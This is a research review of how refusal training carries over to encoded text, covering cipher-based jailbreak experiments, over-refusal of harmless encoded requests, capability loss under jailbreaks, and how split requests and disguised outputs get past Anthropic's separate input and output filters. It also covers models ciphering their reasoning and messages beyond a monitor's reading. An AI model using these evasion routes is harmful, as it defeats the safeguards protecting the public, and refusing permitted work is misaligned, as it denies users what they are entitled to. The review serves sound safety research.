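An invented encoding, like those in bijection learning, avoids most of the uncertainty about what text a model saw in training. In September 2026, Li and colleagues used such encodings to test how well eight models' accuracy and refusals carried over to encoded text.

If refusal training teaches a model to recognise harm, a model that can follow harmless requests in an invented encoding should also refuse harmful ones. If it mainly teaches the model to react to familiar text, as the mismatched generalisation hypothesis from 2023 implies, the model's accuracy on harmless requests should carry over to the encoding better than its refusals do.

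GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy carried over to the encoding better than its refusals did. After learning the encoding, it complied with 13.3% of harmful requests in plain English and 74.3% in the encoding, while its accuracy on two of three tests was no lower than in English. However, its training data included encoded harmful requests with compliant answers. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on harmless encoded text alone, it complied with 1.7% of plain harmful requests and 40.3% of encoded ones.

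### Teaching a model the encoding

The main encoding replaces each letter with another, so "feed the cat" becomes "wppq uxp otu". Li and colleagues wanted text that looked unlike ordinary writing but was still easy to decode.

Before training, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 8B could not use the encoding. They answered none of the encoded test questions correctly and complied with none of the encoded harmful requests. Measuring only harmful answers would have made them look perfectly safe.

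The researchers fine-tuned four open models themselves and GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's service. They used Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.3 Instant without retraining them, putting a 10,000-token block of encoded examples before every request.

They then measured accuracy on 100 questions each from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), and harmful compliance on 100 AdvBench requests that they had kept out of the training data. They ran both tests in plain English and in the encoding.

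After decoding each reply, the researchers had two language models score it for harm from 1 to 5, and counted it as compliance only if both scores were at least 3. A person also labelled 100 of GPT-4.1 mini's encoded replies and agreed with the automated verdict on 96. Judging errors at that rate can't explain a gap of 61 points.

### Accuracy carried over better than refusals

The table gives the results for the fine-tuned models as percentages, first in plain English and then in the encoding.

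| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7 → 53.0 | 89.0 → 90.0 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 13.3 → 74.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0 → 37.0 | 57.3 → 72.3 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 36.7 → 28.0 | 78.7 → 65.0 | 54.7 → 55.3 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 → 40.0 | 75.0 → 68.3 | 75.0 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.3 → 29.0 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 52.7 → 54.0 | 80.3 → 78.0 |

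Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet learned the encoding from their prompts, and their harmful compliance rose from 2.3% to 43.0% and from 0% to 12.0%, respectively. Gemini's accuracy differed between the two forms by only 7.3 points on MMLU, 2.0 on GSM8K and 0 on ARC-Challenge. Claude's accuracy stayed high on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge but fell further on MMLU, where it often withheld an answer or asked for clarification.

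Two of the open models are exceptions. Qwen could barely solve encoded arithmetic problems, and Mistral already complied with most harmful requests in plain English, so the encoding could not increase its compliance much.

Llama scored 15 points higher on ARC-Challenge in the encoding than in English, which suggests that the English scores are a low baseline. They were measured after the models had been through training in which all the harmless instructions were encoded. The original Llama scored 84.3% on ARC-Challenge, 50.7% on MMLU and 77.7% on GSM8K. The retrained model's encoded accuracy was 12 to 14 points below those scores on every test. The table therefore understates Llama's loss of ability, though the loss is still small compared with the change in harmful compliance.

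Exam questions also differ from harmful requests, which are usually for open-ended instructions. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a harmless partner for each of the 100 AdvBench requests. For example, they turned a request for an article on trafficking endangered species into a request for an article on protecting them. They counted a reply as a success only if it coherently fulfilled the request.

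| Model | Harmless partner requests fulfilled, plain → encoded | Harmful compliance, plain → encoded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0% → 98.3% | 13.3% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.7% → 87.3% | 3.7% → 67.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 89.3% → 85.0% | 18.7% → 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3% → 83.7% | 3.7% → 67.0% |

Even Qwen, which failed at encoded arithmetic, fulfilled almost as many harmless requests in the encoding as in English. This is the paper's best evidence that the models could read the encoding about as well as English for this kind of request.

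The gap also appeared with other encodings, models and request sets. Two other substitution rules, one replacing pairs of letters, raised Llama's harmful compliance from 4.7% to 73.3% and from 11.0% to 66.7%. Reversing the text, a well-known disguise, raised Gemini's harmful compliance from 1.0% to 23.3%. Llama 3 70B's compliance rose from 2% to 63%, so the gap isn't confined to very small models. On HarmBench requests, GPT-4.1 mini's compliance rose from 20% to 67%.

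The gap was much smaller in conversations that built up to a harmful request over three turns. With 10% harmful training data, Llama complied in 13.3% of these conversations in English and 18.7% in the encoding.

### What the harmful examples contributed

Encoded harmful requests with compliant answers made up 10% of the training data for every fine-tuned model in the first table. The 10,000-token prompts for Gemini and Claude contained the same share. The models had therefore seen examples of the behaviour that the test measured, although the test requests were new. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the encoding from the effect of these examples in their main in-context results.

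To measure that effect, they retrained Llama 3 8B with different shares of harmful examples.

| Encoded harmful examples in training | Compliance in plain English | Compliance in the encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 61.3% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 79.7% |

The clearest result in the paper is in the first row, where the model complied with about 40% of harmful requests in the encoding despite having seen no harmful examples in it. Adding harmful examples raised compliance by another 27 points, to the 67.7% in the main results.

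Most of the other 60% of replies in the first row were not refusals. In one run that Li and colleagues sorted by type, 41% of the replies complied, 10% refused and 49% were unclear. Refusals had become rare, but many replies still gave no usable harmful answer.

Removing the harmful examples from the prompts had opposite effects on the two commercial models. Gemini's compliance with encoded requests fell from 43% to 11%, compared with 1% in plain English, so most of its original increase evidently depended on those examples. The remaining difference, 11 versus 1 out of the same 100 requests, is still unlikely to be due to chance (exact McNemar test, p at most about 0.006).

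Claude complied with 28% of encoded requests when the prompt contained no harmful examples and 12% when it did. The harmful examples may have made the prompt look more suspicious. The results for Gemini and Claude differ so widely that it is hard to give a typical size for the effect of an encoding alone.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports a smaller effect from harmless training. It describes a two-stage attack on fine-tuning services that trains a model first on harmless examples that teach it a cipher, then on harmful examples written in that cipher. On Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 4 31B, the harmless stage could slightly increase harmful answers, and the second stage increased them further. The models, ciphers and scoring differed from those in the Llama experiment, so it isn't clear why Llama's increase was so much larger.

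Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without any encoding. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes this to damage in the part of a model that turns recognition of harm into a refusal. But general damage doesn't explain Llama's 40.3% well, because the same model complied with only 1.7% of harmful requests in plain English.

A narrower version of that explanation is harder to rule out. Every encoded request in the harmless training data came with an answer, so Llama may have learned to always answer encoded requests. Its compliance would then come partly from what it learned from this data, not only from a gap in the original refusal training. The harmless in-context runs have the same weakness, since all their examples show a request followed by an answer.

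### Adding errors to the encoding

Li and colleagues next corrupted the encoded text to test whether harmful compliance depended on the model being able to read it. They deleted, replaced or inserted characters at random. These tests used Llama 3 8B with 10% harmful training examples. The table compares deletion with insertion.

| Error rate | Deletion: GSM8K accuracy | Deletion: harmful compliance | Insertion: GSM8K accuracy | Insertion: harmful compliance |
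|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.0% | 64.3% | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 52.3% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| 15% | 41.0% | 52.0% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| 20% | 18.7% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 60.7% |
| 30% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 45.0% |
| 40% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 36.0% |

With deletion, accuracy and harmful compliance fell together, and replacing characters had a similar effect. Both results would be expected if a model can comply only with what it can read.

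Inserted characters were an exception to this pattern. At an error rate of 30%, the model solved almost no arithmetic problems but still complied with 45% of harmful requests. An automated judge might have mistaken nonsense for compliance, so the researchers had people read the replies. The readers found that 37% of the replies followed the specific harmful request coherently, 7% were partly related to it, and 56% were irrelevant or gibberish.

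The harmless partner requests gave a similar result. At the same error rate, 28% of replies coherently fulfilled the request and 12% were partly related. Insertion keeps the original characters in order, so the model can often make out the topic of a request. That may be enough to write an article, but solving an arithmetic problem requires every detail. Exam accuracy can therefore greatly underestimate how much a model understands, and a test of refusals needs harmless requests of the same kind as the harmful ones.

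### Agreement with users and social bias

If safety training depends on familiar text, other trained behaviour might also weaken when text is encoded. Li and colleagues tested for sycophancy, measured as agreement with a user's stated view when it contradicted the reference answer. They also used questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, that give too little information to choose between two people. One asks whether a janitor or a professor did better in high school. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The researchers counted how often the model chose the stereotyped answer.

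| Model | Sycophantic answers, plain → encoded | Stereotyped answers, plain → encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% → 68.7% | 2.0% → 15.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0% → 70.3% | 7.3% → 28.7% |

Both behaviours worsened in both models. The rise in bias seems unlikely to come from models misreading the encoded text and sometimes guessing the stereotype. With three possible answers, Gemini would have to guess on about 44% of the questions to reach a bias rate of 15.7%, and GPT-4.1 mini on about 82% to reach 28.7%, yet neither model lost accuracy on encoded ARC-Challenge questions.

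These runs also included 10% encoded harmful examples, and Li and colleagues did not repeat the runs without them. Training on harmful answers could have encouraged other bad behaviour in the same encoding, so the results are weaker evidence than the Llama run with only harmless examples. They do show that the problem can extend beyond refusals.

### Why a high refusal rate needs a harmless control

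GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only 1% of encoded harmful requests. It refused 26% in the encoding and switched to plain English to refuse another 70%. Li and colleagues also tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which returned empty replies marked as refusals to every encoded prompt. They attribute this to new filtering by the provider and left both models out of their results. A test using only harmful requests would make these models look almost perfectly safe, but they may have been rejecting the format rather than the harmful content.

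Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem directly in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on matching topics. They sent each request in plain English and again with some Latin letters replaced by near-identical Cyrillic ones. The encoded version included a line announcing the substitution.

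They calculated a "harm gap", the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing has a gap of zero. The table gives refusal rates as percentages and gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless | Encoded: harmful / harmless | Harm gap, plain → encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 / 10 | 99 / 99 | 82 → 0 |
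| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 / 11 | 91 / 30 | 81 → 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 / 16 | 93 / 48 | 79 → 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 / 1 | 91 / 63 | 37 → 28 |

All four models refused between 91% and 99% of the encoded harmful requests, but they differed much more on the encoded harmless ones. Llama refused 99% of both kinds, so its refusals no longer depended on harm, while Qwen still refused far more of the harmful requests. Encoding raised Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 38% to 91%, but it raised refusals of harmless ones even more, so the increase isn't evidence that Mistral became safer. The gap between Mistral's two refusal rates shrank by an amount that could be due to chance, while the gaps for the other three models shrank by too much for chance to explain.

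Some refusals of encoded text are caused by the announcement that the text is encoded rather than by the encoding itself. In a separate run, Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept the announcement but left the request in ordinary letters. The announcement alone raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%, and substituting the letters raised them further to 99%. On Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference (11% to 12%), while the substituted letters raised refusals to 33%.

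Results differed with a second encoding, the bold alphabet that Unicode provides for mathematics. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so it kept a gap of 18 points. Qwen kept a gap of 77 points. Mistral refused everything, but a separate check showed that it couldn't read any of the text. Mistral would have gotten a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests because it couldn't decode them.

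Poor reading does not explain the results for the Cyrillic letters. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues asked the models to write out the decoded requests, three of the four recovered harmless and harmful ones about equally well. Tülu did slightly worse on the harmless requests (78%, against 88% on the harmful ones), but that difference is too small to explain its harm gap.

However, they told the judge, GPT-5 mini, to count a reply as a refusal even if it only repeated the encoded text or had nothing to do with the request. Two other language models labelled a sample of replies from the project and classed 63% and 49% of the judge's "refusals" as repetition or irrelevance. Leaving out replies that only repeated the text hardly changed the harm gaps for the Cyrillic encoding, but some of the remaining refusals may still be confused replies.

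Leaving out encoded harmless requests as a control can also hide real progress. Tülu 3's developers released versions of the model from three successive stages of post-training. Between the first and last stages, refusals of encoded harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, which could be chance and would look like a slight decline in safety. Over the same stages, refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points. The gap in plain English rose by almost the same amount, from 55 to 80 points, so later training improved the model's behaviour on encoded text without bringing it closer to its behaviour in English.

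Few studies include such a control. Zhang, Xu and colleagues read 11 papers on disguised requests in full, and nine included no harmless requests. Wei and colleagues used only one, their "unicorn" question. Only one paper reported how often a model wrongly flagged a set of encoded harmless requests, and the rate was up to 40% on gpt-oss-20b.

Defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, have a similar problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models trained to reject such attacks did so at high rates but lost much of their accuracy on harmless questions. The models had learned to refuse tasks at the end of a prompt, even when every task in the prompt was harmless.

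Refusing all strangely encoded text may still be a reasonable policy, because few ordinary users send any. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take no position on this. But such a policy blocks a format whatever the content, so the resulting refusal rate is not evidence that the model recognises harm in that format.

### Are refusals tied to form?

Both papers found that changing only the form of a request can greatly affect whether a model refuses it. The models that Li and colleagues had taught to answer encoded requests answered too many harmful ones, while the models that Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested, which had no such training, refused too many harmless ones. A model's response to unfamiliar text may therefore depend heavily on the behavior shown in its latest examples.

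The strongest evidence that refusal is tied to the form of a request comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues added the same refusal examples to Llama's training, either in plain English or in the encoding. The plain examples reduced compliance with encoded harmful requests only from 40.3% to 38.3%, while the encoded examples reduced it to 8.3%. Llama could evidently learn to refuse encoded requests, but training on English refusals did not teach it to.

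The encoded refusals barely affected accuracy on the three exams. However, the paper doesn't report how this version of Llama answered the harmless partner requests. Without those results, we can't tell whether the model learned to recognise harm in the encoding or to refuse anything encoded that doesn't look like an exam question.

"Form" may also mean particular words rather than the alphabet. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that refusals in ordinary English depend heavily on alarming words. Across ten models, the average attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 3.9% to 87.5% after a rewrite that removed such words and aimed to keep the harmful intent. A letter substitution also hides these words, which could explain part of its effect. Encoding the rewritten requests would show how much the unfamiliar alphabet adds.

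Refusal depends only partly on the form of the text. Claude 4 Sonnet refused 79% of harmful requests in an encoding it had just learned from its prompt, and it wrote those refusals in the encoding. Qwen kept three quarters of its harm gap when the letters were Cyrillic. Neither result would be possible if refusal training responded only to familiar text.

These experiments also don't show how a model reads an encoding it has learned. It might translate the text internally into something close to its representation of English and then answer as usual, or it might have learned a shallower mapping from encoded requests to encoded answers, with little connection to what it knows about harm. Simple copying is unlikely, because only 14% to 20% of the words in the commercial models' decoded replies also appeared in the requests.

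If a model fully translated an encoded request internally, its usual refusals should return. Writing the translation out does restore many of them. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on harmless data to write every request in English before answering, its compliance with harmful encoded requests fell from 40.3% to 14.3%. Gemma's fell from 49.3% to 20.7%, close to its 17.7% for harmful plain requests. In 2023, GPT-4 had similarly decoded a Base64 request into English and then declined it.

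Any translation the model does internally therefore affects refusals less than the same translation written out. The internal translation may be incomplete, or it may form too late to trigger a refusal. Measurements of Llama's internal activity suggest that the model still recognizes some harm in encoded requests, though more weakly, but they don't establish that it represents encoded and plain requests in the same way.

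## How much ability a model keeps when requests are heavily encoded

A model that complies with an encoded request may still answer badly, for example because it misread part of the request. Capability loss, which some papers call the jailbreak tax, is the drop in task accuracy that the jailbreak causes.

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much ability five Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on science questions. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort.

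### Replies that comply but don't help

In 2024, Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4. The published example was the beginning of a reply that appeared to give bomb-making instructions. When they read the full replies from their own attempt, most were vacuous or incoherent.

Their scoring method, StrongREJECT, therefore gives no credit for compliance alone. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

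score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets (0.25 + 0.75)/2, or 0.5.

Souly and colleagues compared this score with human ratings of 1,361 replies. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average on the same scale, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that StrongREJECT still performs consistently well against human labels, although a newer method that breaks each judgement into parts did better.

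A convincing answer can still be wrong. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort replies into five kinds: refused, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. If someone asks for a bread recipe, a recipe for soup is irrelevant, "mix the ingredients and bake" is unhelpful, and a recipe with ten times too much salt is incorrect. They found that common judges based on GPT-4 overestimated success by an average of 27%.

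Even experts may struggle to judge whether a model has answered a dangerous request correctly, so researchers measure capability loss mainly on harmless questions with known answers.

### Separating ability from willingness

Souly and colleagues measured how jailbreaks affect a model's ability, separately from its refusals, in two ways. They sent jailbroken harmful requests to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, so a lower score had to reflect a worse answer. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions altered with the same 37 jailbreaks. In both tests, the jailbreaks that safety-trained models refused least often tended to damage the answers most.

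Part of that trade-off may be an artefact, because refusals were counted by searching for phrases, which treats gibberish as compliance. The fall in GPT-4o's accuracy doesn't depend on that count.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made harmless subjects off limits. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and marked the answers. They defined the loss as

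(B − J)/B,

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Leaving out refusals prevents a weak attack from looking like a loss of ability.

The largest loss of ability was 92%, in mathematics, from an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Adding an instruction to answer the forbidden questions caused no loss, so the model could still do the mathematics, and the rewriting attack had caused the errors.

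They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own refusal training by rewording arithmetic problems to mention bombs or drugs. Some attacks got the model to answer more than 99% of these problems, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about unusual but harmless subjects such as unicorns.

The only obfuscation in the eight attacks was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, so the 92% loss is not evidence about heavily encoded text.

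### Losses on five Claude models

Zhu and colleagues collected jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, from testers at the UK and US government AI institutes, and from published research. In their catalogue, 13 of the 19 ciphers are combined with at least one other technique, such as a role for the model to play or instructions to disguise the reply. The experiment doesn't compare any combination with its parts.

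The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. For each combination of model, jailbreak and benchmark, they tried ten prompting strategies, such as telling the model to decode the text first or to criticise its own reasoning, and kept the best score. They scored the plain questions the same way.

Their results include both absolute and relative losses. On a test of biosecurity knowledge, for example, Haiku 4.5 scored 82.2% on plain questions and an average of 55.1% on jailbroken ones, an absolute loss of 27.1 percentage points and a relative loss of 33% (27.1/82.2). The next table averages both measures over the five benchmarks. The middle rows are calculated from the published accuracies.

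| Model | Relative loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 20.4 points |
| Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 16.0 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 12.8 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 9.2 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 11.4% | 8.9 points |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.7% | 7.1 points |

The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks, which these averages don't show. The stronger models handled common encodings such as Base64 and Morse code with almost no loss, while a few ciphers were difficult for every model. If 24 of the 28 jailbreaks had no effect on a model's accuracy and the other four halved it, the average loss would be about 7%.

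An attacker will also care more about how good the answers are than about how much the jailbreak degraded them. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did on plain questions.

### Decoding and the length of the prompt

Stronger models lose less ability partly because they can read more ciphers. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on one benchmark and found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and accuracy, so differences in decoding account for about 63% of the variation in accuracy (0.793²). Haiku 4.5 failed on four ciphers that Opus 4.5 could decode, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed on Base64 in 2023.

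Some ciphers are also much harder than others for models from other developers. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash and reports decoding rates of 44.7% for common ciphers, 24.6% for uncommon ones and 16.3% for newly invented ones. Both models did worse when the hidden text was random characters instead of English sentences, which suggests that they partly guessed the message from familiar patterns. A model may then get the topic of a request right but miss its details, as with Li and colleagues' corrupted text.

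Longer jailbreaks also tend to cause a larger loss of ability. Zhu and colleagues counted the tokens that each jailbreak added to the prompt and found a rank correlation of 0.69 between that count and relative loss, where 1 would mean that a longer jailbreak always causes a larger loss. For instance, a cipher that replaces every letter with a word turns "feed the cat" into ten words. The correlation also held among the ciphers alone (0.59) and among the other jailbreaks alone (0.72), so it doesn't arise merely because ciphers are both longer and harder.

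Zhu and colleagues measured how unpredictable each prompt was to Sonnet 4.5, and the correlation with lost accuracy was weak and not statistically significant (−0.25). However, this measure captures only one kind of unfamiliarity. A long run of rare symbols can look strange but still be easy to predict because the same few symbols keep recurring.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for more capable models. Most attacks reduced ability about as much on Llama 3.1 405B as on the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The two larger models had similar ability to begin with, scoring 93.9% and 95.1% on school mathematics, so a large difference between them was unlikely.

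The kind of attack probably matters too. A cipher keeps all the information in a question, so a more capable model can recover it. When another language model rewrites the question, it may drop or change a detail that even a very capable target model can't reliably recover. In some tests, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question intact, but they didn't rule out every such error.

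### Recall, reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks generally reduced accuracy more on tasks that require reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning a benchmark needs by comparing accuracy on plain questions under the best prompting strategy with accuracy when the model was asked to answer immediately. The table gives that difference in percentage points, followed by accuracy on plain and jailbroken questions.

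| Benchmark | Gain from reasoning | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 1.1 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 6.8 | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 7.5 | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 17.2 | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.7 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |

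The relative loss across all models averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Haiku lost at least 30% on every benchmark, presumably because it often failed to decode the question.

CloningScenarios accounts for two thirds of Opus 4.6's total loss at maximum thinking. The average relative loss on the other four benchmarks is only about 3.5%. CloningScenarios is also a small test. Its published scores all fit a set of 33 questions, which would make each question worth 3 points.

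Reasoning may not have caused that large loss. The questions in CloningScenarios are long, and the median jailbreak added almost 16,000 tokens to them, compared with about 2,200 on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning helps more on GPQA Diamond, yet Opus 4.6 lost only 5.5% there. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern only suggestive, because it rests on five benchmarks that differ in subject and length as well as in how much reasoning helps.

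They propose that decoding competes with reasoning for the same capacity, and that small errors build up over many steps. They didn't test this, but they cite a 2025 experiment by Guo, Sleight and Roger in which models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason while writing in it. If reasoning in the cipher is the main difficulty, a model that decodes a question once and then thinks in English should lose little ability.

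A preliminary test on longer tasks fits this account. The researchers ran a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training on 30 open-ended biology tasks that involved using tools and delegating work to other agents. At first the model decoded its instructions once and did the rest in plain text, which a monitor could have read. The researchers then told it to keep its reasoning, its messages to other agents and its final answer in the cipher.

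Across nine jailbreaks, the model's score fell by an average of 40.0% relative to its score of 58.6% on plain requests. The same model had lost 8% to 15% on single questions. The loss was only 1.7% with ROT13 but 60.7% with Morse code. The largest loss, 75.6%, came from a jailbreak that used no cipher, so encoding was not the only cause.

The 40% figure is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. The model encoded only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher, and encoding every turn might have reduced its ability more. But the researchers adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and one designed for agents might reduce ability less.

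### What multiple-choice scores miss

WMDP questions have four options, so a model that can't read them can still score about 25% by guessing. Above that level, Haiku's accuracy fell from 57.2 points to 30.1, a loss of 47%, compared with 33% before correcting for guessing. The same correction raises the loss on WMDP for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking only from 2.3% to 3.2%.

The answer options can also reveal what an encoded question is about. In the five prompting strategies that used two turns, Zhu and colleagues sent the options in ordinary text after the model had replied to the encoded question. Someone seeking harmful instructions has no answer options to supply and needs a long reply, which gives the model many more chances to make a mistake than a single letter does. The benchmark scores may therefore understate how much ability the model loses on such requests.

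However, Zhu and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers when calculating accuracy, whereas Nikolić and colleagues excluded them. If a suspicious-looking prompt led a Claude model to refuse a biology question it could have answered, the refusal would have added to the measured loss.

Reporting the best of ten strategies assumes a well-prepared attacker. No single strategy was best in more than 20.2% of cases, and using one throughout would have lowered the jailbroken scores by several points for most jailbreaks. A real attacker couldn't grade answers to a dangerous question, but could compare strategies beforehand on harmless ones. Taking the highest of ten scores also raises the result somewhat by chance, especially on a test with 33 questions, though the same is true of the plain scores.

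Zhu and colleagues assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. The results cover only Claude models, but the researchers expect the same trend in other model families. Li and colleagues' experiment with an invented encoding offers some support, since Gemini 3 Flash's exam accuracy changed little. But the experiment tested only one model and one fairly simple encoding, so it can't show how losses change with ability.

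### What developers can assume in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is below a stated level. Zhu and colleagues recommend against relying, in a safety case, on the assumption that complicated encodings spoil a model's answers. A developer might want to use this assumption to argue that its filters reduce risk by forcing attackers to use such encodings.

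An attacker can choose whichever working jailbreak reduces the model's accuracy least, rather than accept the average loss. Some jailbreaks leave the question in plain English. One of these places an automatically generated string of text before the request, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at maximum thinking. Complex ciphers that often got past Anthropic's filter reduced accuracy far more, by roughly a third.

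*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to account for capability loss without assuming it. Testers try to get around a system's safeguards, and the developer grades each answer they get on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). If an encoding ruins the answers, the grades will be low. The developer then uses the grades, and the time the testers needed, to estimate how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

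Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks also accounts for output quality. A jailbreak gets a lower rating for capability gain if only some of its outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out.

If an attacker can easily check the output, for example by running a program, a lower success rate may only mean a few more attempts. Suppose an encoding reduces the chance of a working program from 60% to 36%, a relative loss of 40%. Three independent attempts would still produce at least one working program about 74% of the time. Errors are a better safeguard when the attacker can't recognise them, as with a long laboratory procedure that a novice can't test.

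Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should discount the risk from a jailbroken model only after testing the particular model, jailbreak and task. Developers would also need to repeat the tests for each new model, because a cipher that is too hard for one model may be easy for its successor.

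## Filters around deployed models and rates on recent systems

A strong model can answer an encoded request with little loss of accuracy, so developers can't rely on inaccurate answers to limit the harm when a refusal fails. They therefore run filters alongside refusal training. OpenAI, for example, also uses classifiers that screen traffic in real time and later checks for misuse.

If disguised requests get past refusal training 10% of the time and past a filter 5% of the time, and the two fail independently, 0.5% of requests succeed. In practice the failures may not be independent, since an encoding that hides harm from the model can also hide it from the filter.

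A filter can also make up for a flaw in refusal training. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several versions of one OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biology filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while versions with all their safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test even without the filters.

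### What each kind of filter can read

An input filter screens the prompt, an output filter screens the reply, and an exchange classifier screens the prompt and reply together.

Suppose a developer wants to block advice on feeding cats. A user tells the model to call the cat "the visitor" and cat food "paper", and the model replies, "Give the visitor fresh paper twice a day." An output filter that checks only this reply has no basis for blocking it. An exchange classifier also checks the user's definitions, so it can detect that the reply is about feeding a cat.

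An output filter that can decode Base64 can check a Base64 reply without seeing the prompt, because the encoding rule is public. The prompt matters most when it contains the key, as with a made-up alphabet or a private set of code words.

### Two weaknesses in separate filters

In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow and block. The first version had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes two ways to bypass that design and a replacement for it.

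An attacker could exploit the first weakness by splitting a request into pieces and scattering them through harmless text, such as a long program. No single piece looked harmful to the input filter, but the model could reassemble the request. To exploit the second, an attacker had the model disguise its output by replacing sensitive terms with innocent ones or answering in metaphors. An attacker could use both methods in the same prompt, the first against the input filter and the second against the output filter.

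These attacks often made the answers worse. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. This only slightly reassured the researchers, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

### Screening the whole exchange

The new design replaces both filters with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer partway through. The system stores its earlier processing of the conversation so that it doesn't have to reprocess everything for each batch.

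Cunningham and colleagues expected screening whole exchanges to help with split requests as well as disguised outputs. A model often has to reassemble the pieces in its reply, and the result can resemble ciphers that the classifier has already learned to block. They used their existing type of input classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and needed no special training method.

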